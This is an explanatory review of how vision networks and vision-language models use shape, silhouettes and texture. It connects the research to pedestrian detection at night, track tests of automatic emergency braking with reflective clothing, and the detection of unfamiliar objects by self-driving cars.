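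Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) add in *When Models See Wholes* that high-scoring networks keep track of each patch's position into their deeper layers, while attention adds to the information about what the patch shows. A network needs both kinds of information to represent that the head is at one end of the back.

Networks with a high CSS also tended to be more robust to image noise and to rely more on the object than on the background. CSS had a correlation of 0.81 with noise robustness, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. But these correlations across 86 networks could arise because better training improves several abilities at once.

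### What happens when only the outline is left

The pieces of an anagram still contain painted detail, which a silhouette lacks. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on silhouettes, seven proprietary and 19 with publicly available weights. Each silhouette was a white shape on black, cropped closely, with its longer side limited to 200 pixels. The models had to name the object, and only an exact match with the label counted. The table shows averages for 16 open-weight models.

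| Pictures | Categories | Colour | Silhouette | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive shapes (ImageNet-S) | 100 | 41.4% | 6.2% | 15% |
| Intricate outlines (DIS5K) | 125 | 39.8% | 26.3% | 66% |
| Thin objects (ThinObject5K) | 193 | 47.5% | 46.5% | 98% |
| Common objects in varied poses (PASCAL VOC) | 20 | 64.2% | 44.9% | 70% |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 200 | 10.5% | 0.7% | 7% |
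| Pokémon characters (WTP-Bench) | 1,160 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 25% |

Baranwal and colleagues' results are much more mixed than the severe collapse in accuracy they describe, which they say is universal across architectures and does not depend on model size. Accuracy barely fell on thin objects such as wires and combs, which they attribute to these objects lacking surface texture to begin with. On PASCAL VOC, whose categories include cars and buses, the models kept 70% of their accuracy.

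The proprietary models differed even more from one another. On the Pokémon characters, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.6% in colour and 27.4% in silhouette, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 53.1%, GPT-4.1 from 79.0% to 49.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.2% to 23.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 each named about half of the 1,160 characters from their outlines, so they can make some use of shape. The researchers estimate that dedicated fans manage about 70% for the first generation of characters but close to single digits for later ones, which works out at roughly a fifth of the whole set.

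The claim about size is based on open-weight models with 1 to 26 billion parameters, which all scored close to zero on the Pokémon silhouettes. Most of them could not name the characters in colour either, so the test was unlikely to detect any advantage the larger models had.

Exact-match scoring probably exaggerates the fall. A silhouette shows no fur or colour, so "dog" can be a reasonable answer for an Afghan hound, but the test counts it as wrong. An indigo bunting is hard to tell from other small birds by outline alone, and the study has no human scores for bird silhouettes. Some of the most common errors, such as "broom" for a mop, "bicycle" for a tricycle and "car" for a bus, also suggest that the models used shape. Others look like default guesses, since the models predicted "Afghan hound" more than 17,800 times on ImageNet-S.

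Baranwal and colleagues acknowledge that the 200-pixel limit may have caused some of the errors, and that they did not measure how converting images to two tones affects fine edges. They also used only white shapes on black, the kind of silhouette on which VGG-19 did worst in Baker and colleagues' experiments. Some of the figures in *BareBones* are also hard to reconcile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 53.1% on all the Pokémon silhouettes, but only 33.6% on the oldest generation, which is supposed to be the easiest.

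The steep fall on ImageNet-S is evidence of a weakness, but it does not contradict the anagram results. Choosing among nine animals is much easier than giving the exact name of one of 100 categories, and the anagrams show interior detail as well as an outline.

### Results from later in 2026

Newer models do better on some pictures of this kind, though the improvement has not been steady. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduced photographs of animals to sparse patches of black and white. Eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, named between 54% and 88% of the animals, and people named 71%. The result for people comes from only seven participants, who gave about 35 answers in total. The pictures also keep some markings inside the outline, so they are not pure silhouettes.

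The same models did far worse when the animal was harder to separate from its surroundings. When animals were blended into the shapes of a landscape or other scene, no model named more than about 5% of them, while people named 80%. When Pu and colleagues drew the animals with keyboard characters, GPT-5.1 named 45%, but the newer GPT-5.5 named less than 1%. So newer models are not always better at combining scattered fragments into a whole.

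*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of questions on recognising contours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 24.6% of them correctly in at least one of three attempts, and the later GPT-6 Astra answered 68.9%. When shown a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, GPT-6 Astra called it a cat twice and a tiger once. Su and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned from the ears and stripes without putting the outline together. They kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models, so everyday error rates should be lower than on this benchmark.

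Allowing three attempts also hides inconsistency, which *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured. Its 544 questions form groups of four close variants, on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, these five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

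Some gap is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. It matters more that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made at least one model fail, and few of them concern silhouettes. But their results are a reason not to treat a high single-try score as evidence that a model will be right every time.

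### Which training methods help

The strongest evidence favours learning from large image collections without category labels, either by matching images with captions or by training the network to produce similar features for different views of the same image. Attention alone is not enough, since supervised transformers did poorly on the anagrams, and a human-like shape bias is not enough either.

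In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 32 ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. To avoid the problems of shape bias, they measured the use of shape and texture separately, on pictures that contained only one or the other. Each measure is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the right label among all the network's possible answers, so a right label in second place counts as 1/2 and one in hundredth place as 1/100.

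Distorting textures during training shifted the networks' preference towards shape, as did training them to produce similar features for altered copies of an image. Mixing images together or masking parts of them increased the use of both shape and texture. Training on images altered to make the network misclassify them increased neither, although it had raised shape bias on the older test. The shape pictures included distinctive local parts as well as overall outlines, so the study does not show that the networks learned how the parts are arranged.

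Two other recent studies need similar caution. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found a shift towards shape when language was added to image training, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that generative models lean more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. Both results come from pictures with conflicting cues, so a weaker response to texture could account for at least part of them.

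Training on video may also help models recognise objects by shape. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained transformers on footage from cameras worn on people's heads. Training made the networks' features more alike for frames less than about a third of a second apart, and less alike for other frames. Before training, the networks grouped new objects by colour. Afterwards, the three larger networks grouped them by shape, while the smallest learned to do so only partly. In simulated environments, networks that saw few different views of an object did not develop this ability. A car's cameras also record continuous footage as it moves, but the car mostly drives straight ahead, and Pandey and colleagues did not test whether such footage is varied enough.

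### From large general models to a network in a car

A car's perception network has to process camera images as they arrive, using a computer inside the vehicle. Developers therefore use smaller networks and often store the weights with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits down to 2, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture, but their score on the old shape-bias test rose. An engineer who checked only that score would conclude that compression had made the network's vision more human-like.

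However, model size alone does not determine performance. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) used 500 cases in which a car's front camera filmed a vehicle that later appeared behind the car. The models had to pick out the same vehicle from at least three candidates in the rear view. With a colour crop of the vehicle, GPT-5.5 was right 76.6% of the time. The base version of SigLIP2, a far smaller network that compared image features, reached 74.0%, and the difference was not statistically clear. People reached 92.2%. A vision-language model with only half a billion weights always chose the first candidate.

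When a silhouette replaced the colour crop, GPT-5.5's accuracy dropped to 43.8%, against about 18% for random choice. Of the silhouette results in this group, this one is the closest to road conditions, but the task was to tell one vehicle from another, often similar, vehicle seen from the opposite side. A car doesn't need to make that distinction to avoid a collision. Mots'oehli and Babeli also did not test people on the silhouettes, so part of the drop may reflect information that the silhouettes lack.

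A small driving network could do worse than a large general model because it has less capacity, or better because its developers trained it for one job. Baranwal and colleagues warn that training models on their silhouettes would turn a test of shape understanding into simple pattern-matching. For a car, pattern-matching may be good enough. A detector that has learned many outlines of pedestrians against low sun can recognise another without a general understanding of shape, if it looks enough like the examples. Engineers can find out how well a network recognises silhouettes only by testing it at the precision and resolution it uses in the car.

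## When does a road user appear as a silhouette, and can driving software still detect it?

A road user appears as a silhouette when the camera records a clear difference in brightness between the figure and its background, but almost none within the figure. Low sun is the most familiar cause. The camera's software sets the exposure, which is how long each pixel collects light, to suit the whole scene. Suppose the sky behind a pedestrian has a brightness of 10,000 in arbitrary units, while the shaded front of a dark coat ranges from 4 in the folds to 16 on the shoulders. If the camera stores brightness in 256 equal steps and the exposure puts the sky at step 250, each step covers 40 units. The whole coat then rounds to zero, even though the shoulders are four times as bright as the folds.

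At night, headlights behind a person also turn them into a silhouette, as does a street lamp on the far side of a crossing. US federal guidance therefore recommends placing lamps at least 3 metres before the crossing, so that pedestrians look brighter than their background (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). At dusk, the sky can stay bright after the street has become dark, which makes a cyclist on the crest of a hill look like a dark shape. A distant pedestrian in dark clothes may be darker than the background, but brighter than it once they are close up in the car's headlights. At some distance in between, the pedestrian is about as bright as the background, and even part of the outline fades.

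Backlit images are unevenly exposed, whereas low-light images are uniformly dark, according to *UBLLIE* (2026), a paper on software for brightening pictures. In low light, noise hides surface detail. Light arrives as separate photons, and a pixel that should collect 9 will typically collect between 6 and 12. A fold in a coat that reflects 20% more light yields about 11, a difference too small to show in a single pixel. But if the road behind the coat also yields 11, software can reveal the difference between coat and road by averaging 100 pixels on each side of the boundary, which cuts the noise to a tenth. The outline of a large figure can therefore remain detectable after the detail inside it is lost. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) lists low contrast and severe noise among the reasons detection from ordinary colour images is harder at night.

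Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light a sensor can record in one frame. Engineers usually state it in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀(brightest/darkest), so every 20 decibels is a factor of ten. An ordinary single exposure covers about 60 to 70 decibels, or a few thousand to one. Manufacturers of automotive sensors typically quote 120 to 140 decibels, or one million to ten million to one. These sensors reach that range by combining long and short exposures, or by giving each pixel a more sensitive and a less sensitive part. A sensor with a range of 120 decibels could easily separate the folds of the coat from its shoulders in the example above.

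A sensor with a wide brightness range can still produce silhouettes. A range of a million to one takes about 20 bits per pixel to store in equal steps, and software often compresses this to 8 or 12 bits before the network processes the image. Poor compression can remove the detail that the sensor captured in a pedestrian's coat. A pedestrian can also move between a long and a short exposure, which blurs the edge where the two are combined. No sensor can recover detail from clothing that reflects almost no light.

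### How large is a pedestrian when the car has to brake?

Even in perfect light, a figure can also lose its surface detail if it is far away. At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres a second. If braking starts half a second after the first usable image, the car covers 13.9 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another *v*²/2*a* = 27.8²/12 = 64.3 metres, so the car needs about 78 metres to stop. At that distance, a 1.7-metre adult is 1,000 × 1.7/78 ≈ 22 pixels tall in the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds and for a camera with a longer lens or finer pixels.

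| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Adult's height, focal length 1,000 | Adult's height, focal length 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 107 pixels | 215 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 74 pixels | 148 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 22 pixels | 43 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | 13 pixels | 27 pixels |

In the 22-pixel image, each pixel covers nearly 8 centimetres of the pedestrian. The head is about three pixels tall and two wide, and a leg is about two pixels wide. Facial features, zips and fabric weave are lost. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat, so the stripes of a jumper show only if they repeat every 16 centimetres or more. Blocks of colour, such as a yellow jacket above dark trousers, can survive, but backlight or darkness can remove those too. Software often halves the resolution to save computation, which leaves the pedestrian only 11 pixels tall.

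The classifier experiments also apply less directly to a figure this small, because their objects usually filled much of the picture and a network had to combine distant regions to recognise the whole shape. A 22-pixel pedestrian fits inside a single 33-pixel patch of a BagNet, the network that ignores how patches are arranged, so a driving network could learn the entire figure as one local feature. The harder problem at this distance is distinguishing a person from a post or a narrow tree trunk with so few pixels.

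### What do street-scene networks learn from shape?

Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, tested what networks can learn about streets from images that keep only some of the shape, texture and colour information. They used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken mostly in German cities, in which every pixel has a label such as road, car or person. They smoothed away surface detail but preserved edges to make images that kept shape and colour. For images that kept texture and colour, they filled randomly shaped cells with pieces cut from each class, so that a cell's outline gave no clue to its content. They also made edge maps, which contain little more than the outlines of objects. They trained each network on one of these versions and tested it on ordinary photographs.

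The score was the mean overlap between the network's labels and the human labels across 19 classes. The overlap for a class is the number of pixels with that label in both sets, divided by the number with it in at least one.

| Training pictures | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 65% | 66% |
| The same photographs in grey | 64% | 64% |
| Shape and colour | 42% | 50% |
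| Shape in grey | 28% | 39% |
| Texture and colour | 20% | 32% |
| Outlines only | 13% | 11% |

Shape with colour was the most useful of the reduced versions for both designs. Its advantage was greatest near borders between classes. Within four pixels of a border, the convolutional network trained on shape and colour labelled 56% of pixels correctly, compared with 37% for the one trained on texture and colour. Inside objects, the figures were 89% and 75%. The comparison favours shape somewhat, because the texture pictures also lacked the usual layout of a street, with the road at the bottom and the sky at the top.

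Outlines contain most of what a convolutional network needs to label a street, even though the network trained on them scored only 13% on photographs. When Mütze and colleagues turned the test photographs into edge maps as well, its score rose to 56%, not far below the 65% for a network with all the information. The network had failed to transfer what it learned from outlines to photographs. A network trained on well-lit photographs may likewise fail on silhouettes that it could have learned to recognise.

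In a driving simulator, by contrast, the texture-trained network did better than the shape-trained one in the interior of objects (90% versus 83%), although it still did worse at borders. Mütze and colleagues attribute the advantage in interiors to the simulator's small number of highly distinctive textures. Relying on simulated images could therefore teach a network to use texture more than it should on real streets.

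These networks had to learn from shape because the researchers had removed everything else, but a network trained on complete photographs might still neglect it. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested 23 segmentation networks trained on complete images. They removed texture by smoothing, and disrupted shape by filling irregular cells with random pieces of the same photograph. On smoothed Cityscapes images, the score of DeepLabV3+, a popular convolutional network, fell from 80% to 18%, and that of SegFormer, a transformer, fell from 82% to 39%. Shuffling reduced the scores to 35% for DeepLabV3+ and 40% for SegFormer. Both networks therefore needed texture or fine detail to do well, but without it SegFormer kept about half of its score and DeepLabV3+ less than a quarter.

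The networks that did best on smoothed images also tended to do best on images damaged in other ways. For Cityscapes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. With reduced contrast, which resembles dusk, the three transformers reported in detail kept 81% to 91% of their scores, and the six other networks kept 71% to 78%. Under noise, the transformers kept 61% to 67% and the others 32% to 41%. But the transformers had no clear advantage when Heinert and colleagues filtered out the broad areas of light and dark and left mainly fine edges. They kept 15% to 37% of their scores, and the others kept 23% to 34%. Of these tests, this one comes closest to showing only an outline.

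Near-infrared images are a further test because their textures differ from those of colour photographs but their edges are similar. In *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing*, Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026) trained networks on street scenes from a video game and tested them on real near-infrared images from Seoul. One network, DeepLabV3+, scored 22%, compared with 67% after training on the real images. The researchers then made the game images look like near-infrared ones and repainted parts of them in the styles of various paintings, which raised the score to 50% and closed 63.6% of the gap.

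The researchers attribute the gains to a better balance between texture and shape, but their measurements give that explanation mixed support. DeepLabV3+'s measured shape bias on street scenes fell from 0.43 to 0.39 as its score more than doubled. The adapted textures may instead have become more useful. The gains were largest for roads, vegetation and sky, while the "human" class improved little, which the researchers link to its rarity in the data and the small size of the figures.

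The three studies show that driving networks do not ignore shape, and one likely reason is the training task. A network that gives a photograph a single label can succeed by recognising an animal's fur, whereas a segmentation network makes an error for every pixel it puts on the wrong side of a border. However, a network may need only local contrast to trace a border. The studies show that networks use edges and regions, but not that they recognise whole shapes, because none of the studies rearranged the parts of a pedestrian or a bicycle while leaving the rest of the street intact.

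### How many pedestrians do detectors miss at night or behind obstacles?

Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse two detectors perform at night, using street images from 31 European cities. It averaged each detector's miss rate over nine settings, ranging from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image. The table gives the results for Pedestron, a detector designed for pedestrians. The last column shows its results after further training on 4,000 real night images.

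| Pedestrians | Day | Night | Night, after training on night images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 20% | 14% |
| Standard test group | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| Small | 10% | 17% | 11% |
| Partly hidden | 24% | 31% | 22% |

For the standard group, which excludes the hardest cases, the miss rate nearly tripled at night. Further training removed more than half of the increase, so much of the problem was a lack of suitable training examples rather than a lack of light. Pedestron's overall miss rate also fell, from 20% to 16%, after training on 4,266 daytime pictures that software had converted into night scenes. However, the day and night images show different scenes, so lighting may not fully explain the higher miss rate at night.

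Detectors did much worse in a Finnish study. For *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*, Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026) drove for 60 hours in low light in and around Helsinki and labelled 1,173 pedestrians in the test images by hand. Two standard detectors found only about 15% of them at the setting that best balanced misses against false alarms. The researchers then used a thermal camera, which detects body heat, to label about 50,000 training images automatically. Trained with those labels, the better detector found 21%. Its miss rate on the averaged measure that George and colleagues used fell from 82% to 75%.

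The night-time miss rate was 20% in one study and 82% in another, and such figures mean little without details of the camera, the lighting and the pedestrians. Many of the people in the Finnish images were far away, and an undetected pedestrian 100 metres ahead counts as a miss even if a slow car would have plenty of time to detect them later. Neither study separated backlit pedestrians from poorly lit ones, so neither gives a miss rate for silhouettes.

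In the European data, partial occlusion, where one object hides part of another, increased misses more than darkness did. Occlusion replaces part of the hidden object's outline with a false one. A pedestrian behind a parked car appears to end at the bonnet, and a dark coat may merge with the dark paint. Recognising body parts helps a detector here, because a head above a bonnet is good evidence of a person, and a system that needed to see the whole figure would respond too late.

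The time this saves can decide whether the car stops before hitting someone. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car at 3 metres a second and will reach the path of an approaching car in half a second. The approaching car is 10 metres away and travelling at 40 km/h. With the same half-second delay as before, it needs about 16 metres to stop, so even with a perfect detector it would still be moving at about 30 km/h when it reached the child. If the system had recognised the child's head above the bonnet half a second earlier, the car would have slowed almost to a standstill. If the car had been travelling at 30 km/h instead, it would have stopped just in time without the earlier warning. Better perception therefore helps only if part of the child is visible early enough. Otherwise, the car has to drive more slowly past places where someone could be hidden.

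### What happened when researchers changed a pedestrian's clothes?

Closed-track tests measure whether the whole car responds, not just whether a network labels an image correctly. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, introduced a night test of pedestrian emergency braking. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that more than half of the first 23 vehicles earned only a basic score or no credit.

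In their later study, Kidd and Spivey used three small sport utility vehicles from the 2023 model year: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. Each approached a crossing at 40 km/h while an adult dummy moved across it from the near or the far side. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. The crossing had either no added light, 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux. Kidd and Spivey did up to three runs per condition, for a total of 167.

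The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The next table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much the Honda and the Mazda, with their low beams on, slowed on average before reaching the dummy. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car and added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
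|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in every run except one with reflective strips at 10 lux, when it still slowed by more than 80%. The most consistent result is that neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed at all for the strips, although the Mazda always slowed for plain black clothing and the Honda did so when there was added light. Smaller differences are less certain because each average comes from at most six runs. For example, the Honda's apparent decline from 95% to 62% as the light increased could be partly chance.

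Distance cannot explain these failures, because a car travelling at 40 km/h needs to start reacting only about 16 metres away, where the dummy would be over 100 pixels tall even with the shorter focal length. The Honda had also earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in the regular night-time rating, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. A car that does well with dummies in one set of clothes can therefore fail when the clothes change. Kidd and Spivey suggest that testing with standard dummies may lead manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly.

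The cause remains unknown, as IIHS itself says. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips on black clothing may have looked like "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". This would fit a detector that relies on outlines, because the strips create something like the reverse of a silhouette, with bright details inside a body whose edges are hard to see. But the researchers measured the cars' speed and did not have access to their internal detections. The strips may also have overexposed parts of the image, or the software may have detected an object but assigned it too little confidence to justify braking, or mistaken it for a reflective post.

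Newer cars perform better at night, but not consistently. The US motoring organisation AAA repeated its 2019 night test with four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, including a Tesla Model 3. According to AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), they avoided the pedestrian dummy in 60% of night-time runs, up from none in 2019. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, the cars avoided it in 95% of daytime runs. At night, the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to "complete loss of detection".

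In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC tested six current models, including ones from BYD and Tesla. *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (ntv, 2026) reports that reflective clothing still caused problems in the dark. All six cars stopped for an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest (Hesse, 2026, *ADAC-Studie*), but most did not brake in time for a child in a reflective jacket who ran out from behind a parked car (Auto Świat, *Założył odblaski i "zniknął" dla aut. Nawet nie próbowały hamować*). The two situations also differed in the size of the pedestrian and the time available, so the jacket may not be the main cause of the difference. Reflective clothing still helps human drivers notice pedestrians.

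### Do video, motion and geometry solve the problem?

A self-driving car never has to interpret a single still image. It receives dozens of frames a second, often from overlapping cameras, and can detect that something solid is in the road without knowing what it is. A dark shape that moves independently of the background may be a solid object, even if its surface isn't visible. The segmentation and night-time detection studies described above scored each image separately, so their miss rates may be higher than those of a complete system using the same network.

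How much motion helps depends on the paths of the car and the pedestrian. A pedestrian on a collision course hardly moves sideways in the image, so they barely shift against a distant background. Suppose the pedestrian 78 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h is 3.9 metres to one side and walking towards the car's path at 1.4 metres a second. If neither changes speed, they will collide in 2.8 seconds. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the pedestrian starts about 50 pixels from the centre of the image. Half a second later, they are closer both to the car and to its path, and they are still about 50 pixels from the centre.

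Software that estimates distance well can still tell that the pedestrian is moving, because a post that started in the same position would have drifted outwards by 11 pixels in that half-second. The pedestrian's image also grows from 22 to 26 pixels. But the car travels 14 metres in the half-second it takes to gather this evidence. Motion is therefore more useful for confirming a faint detection than for making up for a missed one. It also helps less when the pedestrian has only just emerged from behind a parked car.

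Two cameras with overlapping views can measure distance without needing motion, as long as they can match the figure's edges between the views. The Subaru's system uses such a pair, which could be one reason for its strong results. The study did not separate the cameras' effect from that of the software, the headlights or how readily the car brakes, so it cannot confirm this.

The track tests are the best available check on the objection, because the cars used live video of a moving dummy. Reflective strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a person by their movement, but Kidd and Spivey found no such benefit for any of the three systems. A car with access to video therefore doesn't necessarily make good use of motion. Those were driver-assistance systems from 2023, and a newer network that learns from long video sequences might do better.

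Such a network would also need suitable training footage, which is scarce in public collections. *NightSteps* (2026), which introduces a set of night-time recordings for predicting whether pedestrians will cross, reports that one widely used video dataset has only three night clips out of 347 and another has none. Companies with large fleets can collect far more, but outside researchers depend on the public data and so have much less opportunity to find out whether video solves the problem.

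## What happens when the car meets an object it was not trained to recognise?

A car's perception system can fail on an object that is close, well lit and in full view if the training data contained nothing like it. Such an out-of-distribution object may be of an unfamiliar kind, like a sofa on a motorway, or a familiar thing in an unfamiliar state, like an overturned truck or a person in a dinosaur costume. Most detectors do closed-set recognition, which means they choose from a fixed list of classes. Open-set recognition adds the option "none of these".

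### How an unfamiliar object gets a familiar name

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score *s* for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With three classes, the probability of class *i* is

*p*(*i*) = exp(*s*(*i*)) / [exp(*s*(1)) + exp(*s*(2)) + exp(*s*(3))],

where exp(*s*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. The table uses invented scores for an overturned truck with its underside facing the camera.

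| | Pedestrian | Car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| exp(score) | 2.7 | 20.1 | 1.6 |
| Probability | 11% | 82% | 7% |

The network classifies the truck as a car with 82% confidence. The three probabilities must sum to one, so whatever makes the truck look unlike a pedestrian or a cyclist raises the probability of "car". Softmax also discards the overall strength of the evidence, because its output depends only on the differences between scores. An ordinary car in plain view might produce scores of 11, 13 and 10.5 and get the same probabilities as the truck.

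Mislabelling the truck as "car" would be fairly harmless, since the planner would still avoid it. Treating it as background is worse, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *CODA* that detectors usually learn to do this with unknown objects. Annotators draw boxes only around the classes on their list. If a training image shows a pushchair, which is not on the list, the training procedure penalises the network for putting a box there. Suppose the network in the example has a fourth class, "background", and the truck's score for it is 4. The probability of "background" is then 69%, and that of "car" falls to 25%. With a threshold of 50%, the truck gets no box, and a planner that relies on boxes would treat the lane as clear. Some detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once, but the truck still gets no box.

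### How often do rare objects turn up?

Each kind of unusual object is rare, but there are many kinds. If a car meets each of 10,000 kinds once every 10 million miles on average, it meets one of them every 1,000 miles. This is called the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks kinds of object from most to least common.

Collecting more training examples only slowly reduces how often a car meets an unfamiliar kind of object. Li and colleagues compare the frequencies of objects in their dataset to Zipf's law, under which the *k*-th most common kind appears 1/*k* times as often as the most common one. With 10,000 kinds, the 100 most common would account for 53% of encounters. Covering the 1,000 most common would still leave out 24% of encounters, and engineers would have few examples of most of the added kinds. Rare objects also make accident-free mileage harder to interpret, because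 the car may not have met the rarest ones yet.

Waymo has measured how rare difficult scenes are in its own driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used automatic rules and a language model to search records of 6.39 million miles, and flagged 6,888 of them. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the flagged miles, or roughly one in every 3,100 miles driven. At that rate, 1,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover about 32 such miles daily. The count includes awkward junctions and reckless cyclists as well as strange objects, so the rate for strange objects alone is lower.

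### Is something there, and what is it?

A car can steer around a sofa without identifying it as a sofa, as long as it detects that something is there. But a closed-set detector, which is trained to recognise a fixed set of object types, detects and classifies objects together, so it can miss an object that it can't classify.

In 2022, Li and colleagues tested detectors on CODA, a set of 1,500 real scenes with 5,937 objects that blocked or were about to block the car's path. More than 90% of the objects were outside the usual classes, such as dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones. A detector got credit for a box in the right place even if the label was wrong. The main measure, average recall, was the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter rules for how well a box must fit. The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on ordinary driving images. Even under a loose rule,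 where the detector's box and the correct box need to share only half of their combined area, no detector found more than about a quarter of the objects.

A detector designed to mark objects as "unknown" did no better overall, with an average recall of 8.3%. Its "unknown" boxes found only 3.4% of the objects from unfamiliar classes. The detectors tested are now more than four years old, and the test was harder because, for most of the scenes, the researchers had discarded any object that an existing detector could already find.

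On a hand-picked part of CODA, the researchers also tried a method that first detects objects without identifying them. It grouped neighbouring lidar points into objects, and used camera networks only to discard background and familiar objects. Under the loose rule, it found 45% of the large objects, while a standard detector found 8%. Many of the objects that the detector missed therefore stood out clearly in the lidar data.

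Identifying an object still matters after the car has detected it. A plastic bag and a lump of concrete can be the same size, but only the concrete justifies an emergency stop. A person in a costume, unlike a statue, may step into the road. Systems for unfamiliar objects therefore differ mainly in how much they are designed to determine about an obstacle beyond its presence.

### Scoring pixels for unfamiliarity

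One approach scores every pixel by how different it looks from the training data. The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax probability. The overturned truck scores only 0.18, so the method misses it. An ordinary pixel on the border between road and pavement may score 0.5, because the network splits its probability between two familiar classes.

Later methods use information that softmax discards. Some use the raw scores, which were 3 for the truck and 13 for the ordinary car. Others measure how far a pixel's features lie from the typical features of each known class, relative to the normal variation within that class. In a third group, developers paste unrelated objects into training images and train the network to give those objects a high unfamiliarity score.

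Fishyscapes, a widely used test, has one part with objects pasted into street photographs and another with real objects on real roads. The next table gives results that *OoDDINO* (2025) collected. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are actually unfamiliar, averaged over all levels of recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels that the method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

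| Method | Pasted objects: average precision | Pasted objects: false alarms | Real objects: average precision | Real objects: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability (2017) | 27% | 23% | 40% | 10% |
| Distance from known classes (2018) | 27% | 12% | 57% | 11% |
| Rescaled raw scores (2021) | 67% | 12% | 23% | 33% |
| RPL, trained with added objects (2023) | 92% | 1% | 71% | 3% |

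Methods have improved a lot, but results on pasted objects can be misleading. The 2021 method was far better than plain softmax on pasted objects and clearly worse on real ones. A pasted object may have unnatural edges or lighting, and a network can learn to detect those instead of the object's unfamiliarity.

The *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark addresses this problem and the inconsistent labels in earlier datasets, one of which counted children as anomalies but not adults. It uses only real images. The anomaly part has 100 test images with 26 kinds of object, which may appear anywhere. The obstacle part has 327 test images with 31 kinds of object, all on the road ahead. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.9% on the anomaly part, without retraining the underlying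 network. A version of RPL still has the best results overall.

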